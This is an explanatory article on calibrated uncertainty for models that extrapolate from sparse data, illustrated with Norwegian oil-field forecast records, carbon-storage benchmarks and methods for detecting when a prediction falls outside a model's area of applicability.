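# Calibrated uncertainty for models that extrapolate from sparse data in high-stakes decisions

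## What calibration means when a model leaves its data

Calibration is agreement between the probabilities a forecaster states and how often the events occur. If a forecaster gives each of a hundred events an 80% chance, about eighty should occur. Meteorologists, petroleum engineers and machine-learning researchers all test for this. Rudner and Toner (2024) write in *Key Concepts in AI Safety*, an introduction for policy readers, that calibration is achievable under laboratory conditions. It is harder to achieve when a model has to extrapolate, or predict for places or conditions where it has little or no data, and some very expensive decisions rest on such predictions.

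Equinor, Norway's mostly state-owned oil company, and its partners plan to decide at the end of 2027 whether to develop Wisting, an oil discovery in the Barents Sea. Equinor's *Proposal for environmental impact assessment programme for Wisting submitted for public consultation* (2026) puts the recoverable volume at just under 500 million barrels of oil equivalent and the operating life at around 30 years. Only a few wells support the volume estimate. Norsk Petroleum's *7324/8-1 (Wisting)* lists the discovery in 2013 and two further wells in 2016 and 2017, and the Norwegian Offshore Directorate's *Well for data acquisition on Wisting (7324/7-4)* (2024) describes another, which found 39 metres of good reservoir rock. Between and beyond the wells, geologists have to rely on seismic images and their experience of similar rock.

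Offshore Engineer's *Equinor Files Impact Assessment for Wisting Project in Barents Sea* puts the cost of an earlier design for Wisting at 60 to 75 billion kroner. That design included a power cable from shore, which the partners have since dropped. Equinor then postponed the decision as costs rose (Equinor, 2022). If the partners go ahead, output will probably begin in 2031 or 2032, according to Offshore Engineer's *Equinor Targets 2027 Go-Ahead for Linnorm, Wisting Developments* (2026). The first production figures would therefore arrive about four years after the decision, and the final total around 2060.

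### Reading a P10–P90 range

Suppose the engineers give an 80% range for Wisting of 350 to 650 million barrels (invented figures). Such a range usually runs from the forecast's 10th percentile (P10) to its 90th (P90), so the forecaster sees a 10% chance that the field yields less than P10 and a 10% chance that it yields more than P90. P50 is the median.

Much of the oil industry uses the labels the other way round. In the Society of Petroleum Engineers' classification standard, *Petroleum Resources Management System* (2025), P90 is the low estimate because there is a 90% chance of recovering at least that much. The Norwegian Offshore Directorate likewise asks companies for a "high (P10)" and a "low (P90)" in its *Guidelines for Reporting Petroleum Resources*. In *Production Forecasting* (2020), Bratvold, Mohus and colleagues used forecasts reported to the directorate but reversed the labels,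 so that P10 is the low value. From here on, P10 means the low value.

When P10 and P90 appear together, a reader can see which convention applies. A reader can't tell from "P10 of 650 million barrels" alone, and anyone who applies the wrong convention will mistake the optimistic case for the cautious one. For the middle figure, the Directorate asks for the expected value (the mean), whereas SPE's best estimate is the P50 (the median). Production can't fall below zero but has no fixed ceiling, so the mean tends to be somewhat higher than the median.

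### Coverage and width

Coverage is the share of outcomes that fall inside their stated ranges. A calibrated forecaster's 80% ranges have a coverage of about 80%. Sharpness is how narrow the ranges are. *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness* (Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery, 2007) treats calibration as a joint property of forecasts and outcomes, and sharpness as a property of the forecasts alone. Anyone can therefore measure the sharpness of the Wisting forecast today, but measuring its calibration also requires outcomes.

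Coverage on its own is easy to fake. Here are three imaginary forecasters, each giving 80% ranges for the same ten fields:

| Forecaster | Ranges given (million barrels) | Outcomes inside | Average width |
|---|---|---|---|
| Studies each field | A different range for each | 8 of 10 | 300 |
| Plays safe | 0 to 5,000 for every field | 10 of 10 | 5,000 |
| Games the test | 0 to 5,000 for eight fields, 0 to 1 for two | 8 of 10 | About 4,000 |

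The third forecaster hits the 80% target exactly without looking at any wells, and nobody could use those ranges to choose between two fields.

Gneiting and colleagues compare two forecasters in a simulation with 10,000 outcomes. In each round, the computer draws a number that stands for the current state of the weather, then draws the outcome from a bell curve centred on that number. The ideal forecaster knows the current state, while the "climatological" forecaster ignores it and issues the same long-run distribution every time. Their 90% ranges cover nearly the same share of outcomes, 90.0% for the ideal forecaster and 90.7% for the climatological one, but the climatological ranges are 4.65 units wide on average, against 3.29 for the ideal ones. Gneiting and colleagues therefore recommend that forecasters make their distributions as sharp, or narrow, as possible, subject to calibration.

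Another forecaster in the simulation is more worrying for anyone who extrapolates, because its errors cancel in the average. Each of its predictions is wrong in one of three ways, chosen at random: centred too high, centred too low, or too spread out. Its 90% ranges still cover 89.5% of outcomes. Similarly, ranges that are too wide near the wells and much too narrow far from them can still cover a respectable 80% of outcomes overall. *Machine learning cannot decarbonise the subsurface until it can be audited* (Menke, Elsheikh and colleagues, 2026) makes this point about conformal prediction, a method that sets the width of a range from a model's errors on held-out data. The method guarantees average coverage, but coverage within one operating regime can still be poor.

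### Two scores that count both

A scoring rule gives each forecast a numerical penalty based on the outcome, so that people can compare forecasters. A rule is *proper* if forecasters get the lowest expected penalty by stating what they believe.

For ranges, the usual choice is the interval score, or Winkler score, after the statistician Robert Winkler. For a range from *l* to *u* that should miss with probability α, the score is

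(*u* − *l*) + (2/α) × (distance from the outcome to the nearest end, if the outcome lies outside).

An 80% range has α = 0.2, so each barrel of a miss adds ten times as much to the score as a barrel of width. Lower scores are better. If the field yields 500 million barrels, a range of 350 to 650 million scores 300 and a narrower range of 450 to 550 million scores 100. If the field yields 400 million, the wide range still scores 300, but the narrow one scores 600, which is 100 for its width plus 10 × 50 for the miss. A range of 0 to 5,000 million scores 5,000 in both cases.

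The factor of ten makes the rule proper. Raising the top of the range by one barrel always adds one point to the penalty, but removes ten points whenever the outcome lies above the range. These effects balance on average when the chance of an outcome above the top is one in ten, so forecasters do best by setting the top at their honest P90. By the same argument, they should set the bottom at their honest P10.

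The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) judges the whole forecast distribution instead of its two ends. Write *F*(*y*) for the forecast probability that the outcome is *y* or less, and *x* for the actual outcome. Then

CRPS = ∫ [*F*(*y*) − 1(*y* ≥ *x*)]² d*y*,

where 1(*y* ≥ *x*) is 0 below the outcome and 1 from the outcome upwards. The integral adds up the squared gap between the forecast curve and that step. There is an equivalent form that suits a forecast made of many simulated values: the average distance from a simulated value to the outcome, minus half the average distance between two simulated values. For a forecast that is a single number, the CRPS is simply the absolute error, and its unit is always that of the outcome. In the simulation of Gneiting and colleagues, the ideal forecaster averages 0.56, the one whose errors cancel 0.61, and the climatological one 0.78. So the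 score separates forecasters whom coverage could not tell apart.

Both scores are meaningful only for comparing models on the same set of outcomes. If forecasts are scored in barrels, a few giant fields will dominate the average. A good score on well-explored fields is weak evidence that a model will predict well for a field unlike any of them.

### Noise and ignorance

A range can be wide because of irreducible variability or because of missing knowledge. Menke and colleagues use the standard terms for these, aleatory and epistemic uncertainty. More data would reduce only the epistemic uncertainty.

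Uncertainty about how much oil lies under Wisting comes almost entirely from ignorance. The volume is fixed, and another well would narrow the range of estimates. Chance plays a larger part in monthly output once the field is running, because drilling today can't show which week a pump will fail.

What counts as noise depends partly on how finely we measure. Two rock samples from nearly the same spot usually differ a little, and geostatisticians, who study quantities measured at scattered places, call this difference the nugget. Fuentes and Patterson (2026) explain in *From Kriging to Spatial AI* that it may be instrument error, real variation on a scale finer than the sampling, or both. Instrument error should be smoothed out of the estimate at a sampled point, but a prediction for a new point has to include the spread from real variation. Closer sampling would resolve some of that variation,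 which would then no longer count as noise.

Ignorance also depends on where the data lie. Fuentes and Patterson show that the uncertainty of a spatial prediction depends on the arrangement of the observations as well as their number, so four wells in a cluster leave more uncertainty about the edges of a field than four wells spread across it. A range built only from a model's past errors on cases close to the training data will be too narrow where the model extrapolates, because those errors include the noise but only a little of the ignorance farther from the data.

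### Why one project cannot settle it

Suppose the partners build Wisting and it yields 320 million barrels, just below the forecast's 80% range of 350 to 650. The miss is weak evidence of bad calibration, because even a calibrated forecaster misses one 80% range in five. An overconfident forecaster whose "80%" ranges hold only 40% of outcomes would miss with probability 0.6, compared with 0.2 for the calibrated one, so the miss favours overconfidence by three to one. A hit would have favoured calibration by two to one. One field cannot provide much more evidence than that unless the outcome is so extreme (20 million barrels, say) that the forecast gave it almost no chance.

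Even that evidence arrives slowly and is hard to interpret, since Menke and colleagues describe field outcomes as confounded because other things change in the meantime. If the partners withdraw in 2027, there will be no outcome at all.

Calibration is therefore a property of a forecaster or a method over many cases. For a set of forecasts, Bratvold and colleagues require that about 80% of outcomes fall between P10 and P90, and that the average forecast be close to the average outcome. They found that Norwegian production forecasts met neither condition. Forecasts are optimistic when their central estimates are too favourable on average, and overconfident when their ranges are too narrow, wherever they are centred.

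Low coverage alone cannot show whether a forecaster's ranges are off-centre or too narrow. If errors follow a bell curve, 80% ranges that have the right width but sit one standard deviation too high will cover only about 60% of outcomes, with 39% falling below the range and 1% above. Ranges that are centred correctly but about a third too narrow will also cover about 60%, with 20% of outcomes falling on each side. The first fault is fixed by moving the range and the second by widening it, so it helps to count the misses on each side separately. These counts mean very little with only a handful of fields, and distinguishing 80% coverage from 60% takes dozens of outcomes.

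### Three ways for conditions to change

Checking calibration on past cases assumes that they resemble the cases that matter. Distribution shift is any difference between the conditions that produced the training data and the conditions in which the model is used. Past data help much more with some forms of shift than with others.

A commuter logs the weather and how long each drive to work takes, and a model uses the log to give an 80% range for tomorrow's drive time.

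**Covariate shift** is a change in the mix of inputs while the relation between input and outcome stays the same: *p*(*x*) changes and *p*(*y*|*x*) does not. Suppose three in four days in the commuter's log were dry, and the model's ranges covered 95% of dry drives but only 35% of wet ones. Overall coverage was 80%, and the model looked calibrated. If three in four days are wet the next winter, coverage falls to 50%, even though wet drives take as long as they did before. The commuter could have predicted this drop, because the weather record shows the new mix before any new drives, and the old wet days show how the model does in the rain. To correct for the shift, the commuter only has to give those wet days more weight, provided there are enough of them.

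**Conditional shift** is a change in the relation between inputs and outcomes, *p*(*y*|*x*). For example, the council digs up the main road, and a drive on an ordinary dry Tuesday takes twenty minutes longer. The inputs still look familiar, so comparing old and new weather won't detect the change; only new drives can reveal it. A long log of past drives can at most give a rough idea of how often the roads have changed before, and by how much.

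**Extrapolation without overlap** is prediction for inputs that the training data do not contain. Suppose it snows, and a commuter's log of drive times has no snowy days. If the log has a column for snow, the gap is easy to spot, but the drive time is still hard to predict. Two models may fit every dry and wet day equally well and then predict forty minutes and three hours for the snowy day, and the log gives no basis for choosing between them. The commuter's estimate has to come from an assumption about how the pattern continues, or from someone else's experience of snow. The problem is worse if the log has no column for snow, because the model then treats the day as a familiar cold, wet one.

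Rudner and Toner use a similar case, a self-driving car trained in San Francisco and sent to Boston in winter. Engineers who plan for Boston can prepare for snow fairly easily. But Rudner and Toner argue that engineers cannot verify in advance that a system will judge its own reliability correctly in conditions nobody has tested.

Wisting could involve all three. If the wells are in the better parts of the reservoir, their average overstates the quality of the whole field, and seismic images of the rest can help correct for that. According to Norsk Petroleum, the oil lies in sandstones of different ages, and a link between seismic signal and rock quality that holds in one of them may fail in another. The forecast also covers 30 years of production from a field that has not yet begun to produce. The reservoir is unusually shallow. The 2024 well ended 870 metres below sea level, under 396 metres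 of water, so it passed through less than 480 metres of rock. Engineers can use production histories from deeper fields, but they cannot determine from the wells at Wisting how well those histories apply there.

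## How reservoir forecasts have turned out

When an oil company in Norway commits to developing a field, it sends the Norwegian Offshore Directorate a forecast of yearly production, with a low, a mean and a high figure. The directorate has collected these forecasts since the mid-1990s, and it publishes each field's actual production. The forecasts are confidential, so outsiders could not compare them with the production figures. Bratvold and colleagues obtained access on condition that they name no fields or companies. Their 2020 paper was the first public study of how good such ranges are.

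### The first 32 fields

Norway approved 85 oil and gas fields between 1995 and 2017, and 56 of them had usable oil forecasts and some production data. For each of these fields, Bratvold and colleagues compared the forecast closest to the final investment decision, when the partners commit their money, with production over the first four years. Those years matter most to the decision because companies discount later income heavily. Comparisons over later years are also less fair, because companies often drill extra wells that the original forecast did not include.

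Many fields also started late, by 202 days on average against a planned development time of two years and eight months. The study shifts each forecast so that its first year lines up with the first year of actual production, so these delays don't count as forecast errors.

Yearly percentiles, unlike yearly means, cannot be added to get the four-year figure. Bratvold and colleagues instead fitted a lognormal distribution (a lopsided bell curve that cannot go below zero) to each year's reported mean and P10. They then added the four means and the four variances, fitted another lognormal distribution to the totals, and read off its P10, P50 and P90. For fields too new to have four years of production, they used the years available. They excluded fields whose forecasts had no low and high figures, or had figures identical to the mean, which left 32 fields.

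Of the 32 fields, 19 (59%) produced less than their P10, ten (31%) produced between their P10 and P90, and three produced more than their P90. If the forecasts had been calibrated, about three fields would have been below the range, 26 inside it and three above. Production was below the mean forecast in 27 fields (84%), and about 30% of the fields produced less than half their mean forecast.

With only 32 fields, the results are compatible with a true coverage of about 16% to 50% if the fields are independent, but not with 80%. The misses also suggest that the ranges were both too high and too narrow. If the ranges had been the right width but too high, a shift large enough to put 59% of outcomes below P10 would have left fewer than 1% above P90, yet three fields landed there. If the errors follow a bell curve, both counts fit only when the outcomes are spread about 2.4 times as widely as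 the forecasts implied. That estimate is rough because it depends on those three fields.

Forecasts were about equally poor for small and large fields, and for old and new ones. On a smoothed curve, the average shortfall was about half of the forecast for fields approved in 1996, had disappeared by 2008, and was back at about half by 2017. The share of outcomes inside the forecast range stayed below 80% in every year and, if anything, drifted down. Over the same 22 years, the yearly number of papers on probabilistic production forecasting grew by more than 600%.

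### How solid is the 31%?

The guidelines issued by the directorate in 2000 and the Ministry of Petroleum and Energy in 2010 did not specify which percentiles companies should use for the low and high figures. Bratvold and colleagues treat all these figures as P10 and P90. Some early forecasters may have meant a narrower range, such as P25 to P75, which should have half the outcomes inside it and a quarter below. But even if every company had meant that, the actual 31% inside and 59% below would be poor. The ambiguity also does not affect the mean forecasts, which were too high in 27 of 32 fields.

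A more serious problem is that the study adds the yearly variances, which is correct only if errors in different years are independent. Suppose a forecaster gives a range of 8 to 12 million barrels for each of four years. If the errors are independent, they partly cancel, and the four-year range is about 36 to 44 million. If the error is the same every year, nothing cancels and the range is 32 to 48 million, twice as wide. The second case is probably closer to the truth, because the quality of a field's rock changes little from year to year. Some of the overconfidence the study measured therefore comes from adding the variances.

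The evidence for the end of the trend is also weak. The study had only three, two and one years of production data for fields approved in 2015, 2016 and 2017 respectively. The data are grouped by calendar year, so a field that was due to start in January but started in November will fall far short of its first-year forecast, whatever the reservoir is like.

Nesvold and Bratvold (2022), in *Debiasing probabilistic oil production forecasts*, used the same source and avoided some of these problems. They recovered forecasts that the first study had discarded because of misprints and added newer production data, which gave them 71 fields with at least two calendar years of production and 66 with four. Most companies had also reported cumulative ranges, so they had to combine yearly ranges for only seven fields.

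| Forecasts | Fields | Below P10 | Inside P10–P90 | Below the mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calibrated | | 10% | 80% | About 50% |
| Bratvold and colleagues, after four years | 32 | 59% | 31% | 84% |
| Nesvold and Bratvold, after two years | 71 | Almost 60% | Under 30% | Not given |
| Nesvold and Bratvold, after four years | 66 | About 40% | About half | Almost 70% |

The later four-year figures are clearly milder. More fields and wider cumulative ranges probably both contributed, though nobody has measured how much each did. Still, coverage was about half, far below 80%, and it stayed near that level through the tenth year.

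Over the first five years, the fields delivered about 20% less oil than their mean forecasts. By year ten the average field had caught up, partly because companies had abandoned some disappointing fields and put a lot of new money into the good ones. The production therefore no longer came from the project in the forecast.

Nesvold and Bratvold also tried removing the optimism by shifting every forecast down by the average shortfall. Coverage hardly changed, because fewer fields fell below P10 but the number above P90 rose by about as much. Taking 20% off the middle figure would therefore leave the range about as unreliable as before.

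These results leave out late starts. Nesvold and Bratvold (2022) include them in a companion paper on the same 71 fields, *Field Features Do Not Explain Greenfield Production Forecasting Bias*. After two forecast years, the average field had produced only about 60% of its mean forecast, and more than 70% of fields were below P10. To estimate the effect on project value, they also discounted the volumes at 8.5% a year. Over four years, the loss was 23.7% without the delays and 30.6% with them, so roughly three quarters of it came from shortfalls after production began.

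For 12 fields, Nesvold and Bratvold could compare the forecasts that companies sent the government with those the companies used internally. The two were almost identical, which suggests that the companies were not keeping better forecasts to themselves.

### Outside Norway

Oil and gas projects outside Norway have also fallen short of their forecasts. Nandurdikar and Wallace (2011) studied nearly 150 large projects around the world. According to *Production Forecasting Optimism* (2015), a conference abstract on the causes of such shortfalls, they found that projects delivered about 75% of the production forecast at approval, and about 55% where the reservoir had caused problems. Their data contain only single-figure forecasts, so they can be used to detect optimism but not to assess the width of forecast ranges.

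Nandurdikar and Wallace also had project teams rate their own forecasts. The teams rated 75% of the forecasts "good" or "excellent", but Nesvold and Bratvold point out that these did no better than the rest. Peer review and risk modelling didn't help much either, since every project with a large shortfall had used them.

Oil companies listed in the United States and Canada report in reserves filings how much they expect to recover from their fields, and revise the figures as they learn more. "Proved" reserves are a low estimate that should have a 90% chance of being met, so about 90% of revisions should be upward. In *Technical Revisions Reveal Overconfidence in US and Canadian Reserves Estimates*, Lee, Gomez and McVay (2020) examined the filings of 66 companies from 2007 to 2017. They found that 72% of revisions were upward in Canada and 51% in the United States.

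Canadian companies also report "proved plus probable" reserves, which should be revised up about as often as down, and 54% of those revisions were upward. Their middle estimates were therefore about right, or even slightly cautious, while their low estimates were not low enough. This means the Canadian companies were overconfident but not optimistic. US companies report only the proved figure, which isn't enough to tell whether a range is too narrow or too high. Lee and colleagues can therefore say only that the US filers were extremely overconfident, extremely optimistic but less overconfident, or somewhere in between. Revisions are also estimates, and the final volumes may differ from them.

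Other look-backs, usually less detailed, come from consultancies and the trade press. JPT's *Instilling Realism in Production Forecasting Decreases Chances of Underperformance* mentions a benchmarking study of 59 major projects, most of which missed their forecasts. Galav, in *Understanding long-term production shortfalls vital to lowering costs*, reports that projects in the consultancy IPA's database fall short of plan, on average, for as long as ten years. The Norwegian record is better, with average cumulative production catching up by year ten. The consultancy Westwood looked at 70 producing fields and found that half were not performing to expectations, according to Oilfield Technology's *Why so many oil and gas projects fail to produce as planned*.

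### Tests where nobody needed a project approved

People who forecast for an oil company usually have a stake in the answer. Researchers have also set forecasting problems in which nobody has a stake, so they can see which errors remain without that incentive.

PUNQ-S3 is a simulated reservoir. One member of a European research project built it around 2000, simulated eight years of production, and gave the other participants those figures and some information about the geology. They had to predict total oil recovery after 16.5 years and state their uncertainty. *Methods for quantifying the uncertainty of production forecasts* (Floris, Bush and colleagues, 2001) compared the methods they used. The participants' answers varied widely, even though everyone had the same data. One reservoir isn't enough to measure how often anyone's ranges contain the true value, but the exercise showed that the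 width of a range depends a good deal on who computes it and how.

The FluidFlower study tested forecasters against a physical experiment. A team at the University of Bergen filled a flat, glass-fronted tank, nearly three metres wide, with layers of six different sands, arranged to resemble the geology off Norway. They injected carbon dioxide for five hours and tracked where it went over five days, and they ran the experiment five times. Nine research groups from around the world tried to predict the result from photographs of the layers and measurements of the sands. *The FluidFlower Validation Benchmark Study for the Storage of CO2* (Flemisch, Nordbotten and colleagues, 2023) reports that the groups worked alone for three months, compared results with each other for another three, and saw the experiment only after submitting their final forecasts.

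Most groups got the general picture right. The gas collected under the layers of fine sand, dissolved in the water, and sank in fingers, much as the models predicted. But for most of the quantities the organisers asked about, the groups' P10–P90 ranges did not overlap. When two such ranges don't overlap, each group gives the other's range at most a 10% chance of containing the answer, and at least one of the ranges must miss. The groups had just spent three months discussing each other's results, but this had not made them much less confident in their own.

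The pressure forecasts show that a range can be too narrow even when the physics is right. The groups correctly expected the injection to have almost no effect on pressure in the tank, and most gave very narrow ranges. All their ranges together spanned less than 40 millibars. But the tank was open to the air, and in a Bergen winter the air pressure alone varies by more than 50 millibars. It seems that the groups modelled the tank carefully but overlooked this variation, which they could have looked up.

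The forecasts were more accurate for some quantities than for others. Estimates of how much carbon dioxide dissolved in the upper left of the tank were scattered, but their median was very close to the measured average. The median estimate of how much entered the sealing layer at the top of another region was about half the amount measured in the experiment.

Nordbotten, Fernø and colleagues (2024), in *Experimentally assessing the uncertainty of forecasts of geological carbon storage*, analysed the forecasts together with questionnaires on how confident the participants were. Overall, the forecasts were not biased towards making carbon storage look better or worse than it was, but their ranges were too narrow. The participants indicated that their own ranges and those of the other groups were probably too narrow, but they did not realise by how much.

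This is good evidence that experts can be overconfident without being optimistic or having a project to defend. But it comes from only nine groups and one tank, and a group that misjudged how fast the gas dissolves would get several answers wrong at once. A real storage site is harder to forecast, because nobody has a photograph of every layer and the rock varies within each one. Ranges probably wouldn't be better calibrated under those conditions, though forecasters who know they have little data might at least widen them.

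The Society of Petroleum Engineers then organised a larger comparison of carbon-storage simulations, known as SPE11. *Benchmarking CO₂ storage simulations* (2025) reports that 45 groups signed up and 18 delivered valid results. SPE11 compared the models only with each other, so it can't show which group was right. The paper attributes much of the variation in results to undocumented human choices in setting up and running the simulations. A single team that runs its own model a thousand times will see none of that variation, because it makes the same choices every time.

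### Why the forecasts miss

The Norwegian record has far too few results above forecast for luck alone to explain the shortfalls, because luck should produce about as many of one as the other. Four other explanations are more plausible, and more than one could be true.

People planning a project tend to think through how it will go and pay too little attention to how similar projects went. Bratvold and colleagues call this honest mistake a delusion, as opposed to a deception. Feedback would help, but it takes years to find out whether a field's forecast was right, and by then the forecasters have often moved to other jobs. Nandurdikar and Wallace found that shortfalls had been investigated in only 30% of the projects they studied. Weather forecasters, who learn the next day whether they were right, now make seven-day forecasts as accurate as their five-day forecasts were about two decades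 earlier.

A team that wants its project approved has a reason to inflate its forecast of how much oil the project will produce. Bratvold and colleagues find a hint of this, as forecasts were more optimistic after periods of low oil prices, when a project needs more barrels to look profitable. The oil price three years earlier explains 57% of the variation in average optimism, while the price in the same year explains only 5%.

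That 57% is weaker evidence than it appears, because it comes from the smoothed curve of optimism instead of individual fields. The curve slowly rises once and slowly falls once in 22 years, so with several lags to choose from, it would not be hard to find another slow-moving series that fits it. When Nesvold and Bratvold tested individual fields, with the oil price two years before approval as one of 16 possible predictors, their models could not predict the shortfalls.

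Companies tend to drill their first wells where the reservoir looks best, so the sparse early data make the field look better than it is. *Improving Reservoir Production Forecast Accuracy*, a 2016 conference abstract, attributes 25–50% of forecast optimism to sparse data, 25–50% to human bias, 20–30% to coarse model grids and 10–15% to the optimisation of well positions. The researchers studied human bias partly by having people play engineers and managers. The top ends of the ranges add up to 145%, so they are best read as a rough ranking.

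If sparse data were the main cause, fields with more appraisal wells should have better forecasts. The Westwood study supports this: 70% of its fields with limited appraisal failed to perform to plan, compared with half of all its fields. Nandurdikar and Wallace also linked shortfalls to the appraisal strategy. But Nesvold and Bratvold found that in Norway, neither the number of appraisal wells per square kilometre nor the number of well tests helped to predict a shortfall. They also object that the earlier analysis relied on borderline statistics and was not tested on fields held out from the fit. With only 66 to 71 fields, though, their own test could easily miss a modest effect. Companies may also drill more wells in fields they already know to be difficult, which would hide any benefit from the extra wells.

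Selection can make the forecasts for developed fields too high on average, even if every estimate is honest and unbiased. Suppose a company has three fields that will each yield 100 million barrels, and can afford to develop one. Its engineers' estimate for each field is equally likely to be 80 or 120 million, independently of the others. The company picks the field with the highest estimate. Seven times out of eight, at least one estimate is 120 million, so the winning estimate averages 115 million. The field then yields 100 million, 13% less than that average.

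Smith and Winkler named this the optimizer's curse in a 2006 paper. It affects only forecasters who take their estimates at face value. Someone who knows that such fields usually yield about 100 million barrels would lower an estimate of 120 million before comparing it with other estimates, and the disappointment would go away. The same thing can happen within a single field when engineers search a computer model for the best places to drill, since some places will look best only because of errors in the model.

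Even a solid correlation with the oil price would not prove that anyone had inflated a forecast, because selection could also produce that pattern. Suppose estimates for such fields are equally likely to be 80, 100 or 120 million barrels, and the fields again all yield 100. When the price is high, the company develops every field with an estimate of at least 100, and their estimates average 110. When the price is low, only the fields estimated at 120 still look profitable. The average shortfall rises from 9% to 17%, although the engineers have done nothing differently.

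### What separates the explanations

There is better evidence about why the ranges are too narrow than about why the middle figures are too high. Selection makes low outcomes more common and outcomes above P90 rarer. If a company picks the best-looking of three equally good fields, and its ranges are otherwise honest, about 27% of outcomes will fall below P10 and only one in a thousand above P90. In Norway, about one field in ten came out above P90. Inflating the forecast also makes outcomes above P90 rarer, unless the team narrows the range as well to make the project look safe. FluidFlower's ranges were too narrow even though it involved no selection and no project to approve. The Canadian reserves are similar evidence, so honest overconfidence is the best explanation for the narrow ranges.

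Optimism is harder to explain. Forecasts made for project approval are strongly optimistic, while those in FluidFlower showed no optimism, which is consistent with strategic inflation. But FluidFlower also involved no project selection, and its participants could see the whole cross-section instead of a few wells in the best spots. All three possible causes were absent, so we can't tell from this result which of them mattered.

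The directorate's files could help distinguish deliberately inflated forecasts from honest errors, because companies update their forecasts every year. A team that inflated a forecast to get its project approved might lower it in the next update, before new wells have provided any data. If the forecast was an honest mistake, or the project was selected because its estimate happened to be high, the figure should stay the same until new data arrive.

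## Recognising when a prediction is an extrapolation

Many models give no warning when a new case is far from their training data, so it is important to check that distance before trusting any prediction range. For example, a random forest averages the predictions of many decision trees, and each tree predicts the average of some group of training cases. Beyond the edge of the data, each tree's prediction stays constant. *Predicting into unknown space* (Meyer and Pebesma, 2020) shows that the usual range, which is based on the disagreement between trees, also keeps the same width there, however far away the new case is.

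### Distance on the map

The simplest measure is the distance to the nearest sample, which is most informative when compared with the distances between samples. *The CAST package for training and assessment of spatial prediction models* (Meyer, Milà and colleagues, 2024) makes this comparison for a map of plant species richness in South America. The vegetation plots behind the map are clustered, so most plots have a close neighbour, while much of the continent is far from any plot. Good performance on plots close to the training plots is therefore weak evidence of good performance on the rest of the map.

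Whether a distance counts as far depends on how quickly the quantity changes from place to place, and it can also depend on direction. In an example from Fuentes and Patterson, air pollution may stay correlated over longer distances along the prevailing wind than across it.

Map distance can also miss a change in a model's inputs. Sialelli, Young and colleagues (2026) warn in *From Machine Learning to Large-Scale EO products* that providers process satellite images differently. If a team trains a model on one provider's images and runs it on another's, the inputs shift even at the training sites, where the map distance is zero.

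### Distance in the inputs

The alternative is to measure distance between the inputs, such as temperature, rainfall or depth. These have different units and often move together, and the Mahalanobis distance corrects for both. For a new case *x*, and training data with mean *μ* and covariance matrix Σ, it is

*D* = √[(*x* − *μ*)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (*x* − *μ*)].

Suppose that deeper reservoirs in a data set are usually hotter, with a correlation of 0.9. A reservoir one standard deviation deeper and one standard deviation hotter than average has *D* = 1.0. One that is just as deep but one standard deviation cooler than average has *D* = 4.5. Neither its depth nor its temperature is unusual, so a check on each input separately would pass it, but the combination is rare. If the two inputs follow a bell curve, 95% of cases like the training data have a *D* below 2.4, which makes 2.4 a natural threshold.

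The Mahalanobis distance treats the data as a single oval cloud. If half the reservoirs are shallow and half are deep, the mean falls between the two groups, so a reservoir of medium depth gets a distance near zero even though the data contain nothing like it.

### The dissimilarity index

Meyer and Pebesma avoid this problem by measuring the distance to the nearest training case instead of the mean. Their dissimilarity index takes four steps:

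1. Standardise each input by subtracting its training mean and dividing by its training standard deviation.
2. Multiply each input by its importance in the model, for example the increase in error when someone shuffles that input's values.
3. Find the distance *d* from the new case to the nearest training case.
4. Divide *d* by the average distance between all pairs of training cases.

This invented example has three forest plots, A to C, and three new places. Temperature has an importance of 3 and rainfall has 1.

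| | Temperature | Rainfall | Standardised | Weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plot A | 10 °C | 600 mm | (−1, −1) | (−3, −1) |
| Plot B | 15 °C | 1,000 mm | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |
| Plot C | 20 °C | 800 mm | (1, 0) | (3, 0) |
| Hot place | 25 °C | 800 mm | (2, 0) | (6, 0) |
| Wet place | 20 °C | 1,400 mm | (1, 3) | (3, 3) |
| Very hot place | 30 °C | 800 mm | (3, 0) | (9, 0) |

The distances between the plots are √13 = 3.61 (A to B), √37 = 6.08 (A to C) and √10 = 3.16 (B to C), which average 4.28. The hot place is 3 units from plot C, its nearest plot, so its index is 3/4.28 = 0.70. The wet place is also 3 units from plot C and has the same index, because three standard deviations of rainfall count as much as one of temperature. The very hot place is 6 units away, so its index is 1.40.

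### The area of applicability

Meyer and Pebesma turn the index into a yes-or-no test by using cross-validation to set a threshold. In cross-validation, modellers split the data into groups called folds, hold out one fold at a time, and measure the error of a model trained on the rest. Meyer and Pebesma compute the index of each training case relative to the nearest case *outside its own fold*. These values show how far each case was from the model's training data when the modellers measured the error. The threshold is based on these values, and the area of applicability is everywhere the index stays below it.

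If each plot in the example is its own fold, the three training values are 0.84, 0.74 and 0.74. With 0.84 as the threshold, the hot place and the wet place are inside the area and the very hot place is outside. The hot place is inside even though it is five degrees hotter than any plot, because the plots are so scattered that cross-validation already involved predicting across gaps that large. The cross-validation error should apply inside the area, but that error may be large.

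The threshold is partly a convention. In 2020 Meyer and Pebesma chose the 95th percentile of the training values. Their 2021 journal version instead uses the 75th percentile plus 1.5 times the interquartile range, according to Mahoney's *waywiser* (2023), a software package that also computes the index. *waywiser* rescales the data within each fold and gets slightly higher thresholds than the original software, so the two can classify borderline places differently. The method is still in use. *Geospatial embeddings detect old-growth forests but buffered spatial validation narrows their advantage* (2026) applies it to find where in the Carpathians a forest model should hold.

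Meyer and Pebesma chose the 2020 threshold using 972 simulated mapping tasks in Europe, for which they knew the true value everywhere. Inside the area, the real error matched the cross-validation error on average, and outside it was much larger. In one task with 50 training points and outcomes between 0 and 1, the typical error was 0.07 inside and 0.38 outside, compared with a cross-validation error of 0.08. The index correlated with the actual errors at 0.71, or 0.62 without the importance weights. The disagreement between trees showed a quite different pattern from the errors.

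When the training points were clustered, with ten around each of the 50 sites, random folds put neighbours on both sides of the split and gave an estimated error of 0.021. Holding out whole clusters gave 0.039. The random folds have a small area of applicability, where the true error is 0.024, while the whole clusters have a much larger one, where it is 0.043. Each estimate is therefore roughly right in its own area, but the lower one would understate the error if quoted for the larger area.

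These simulations favour the index, as Meyer and Pebesma acknowledge, because the outcome was a clear function of the inputs and most of the error came from gaps in the data. When the inputs predict the outcome poorly, distance explains less of the error. There is some support from real measurements, though. In *A General Approach for Determining Applicability Domain of Machine Learning Models*, Schultz, Wang and colleagues (2024) applied a related measure, based on the density of the training data, to properties of materials. Cases in sparse regions had larger errors, and the models' own uncertainty estimates were also less reliable there, so a wide range from the model is not enough to make a distant prediction safe.

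The index also doesn't show whether a place is near one isolated plot or fifty. Meyer and colleagues therefore count the training cases within the threshold distance. They also fit a curve of error against the index, so that a map can show expected error rising gradually.

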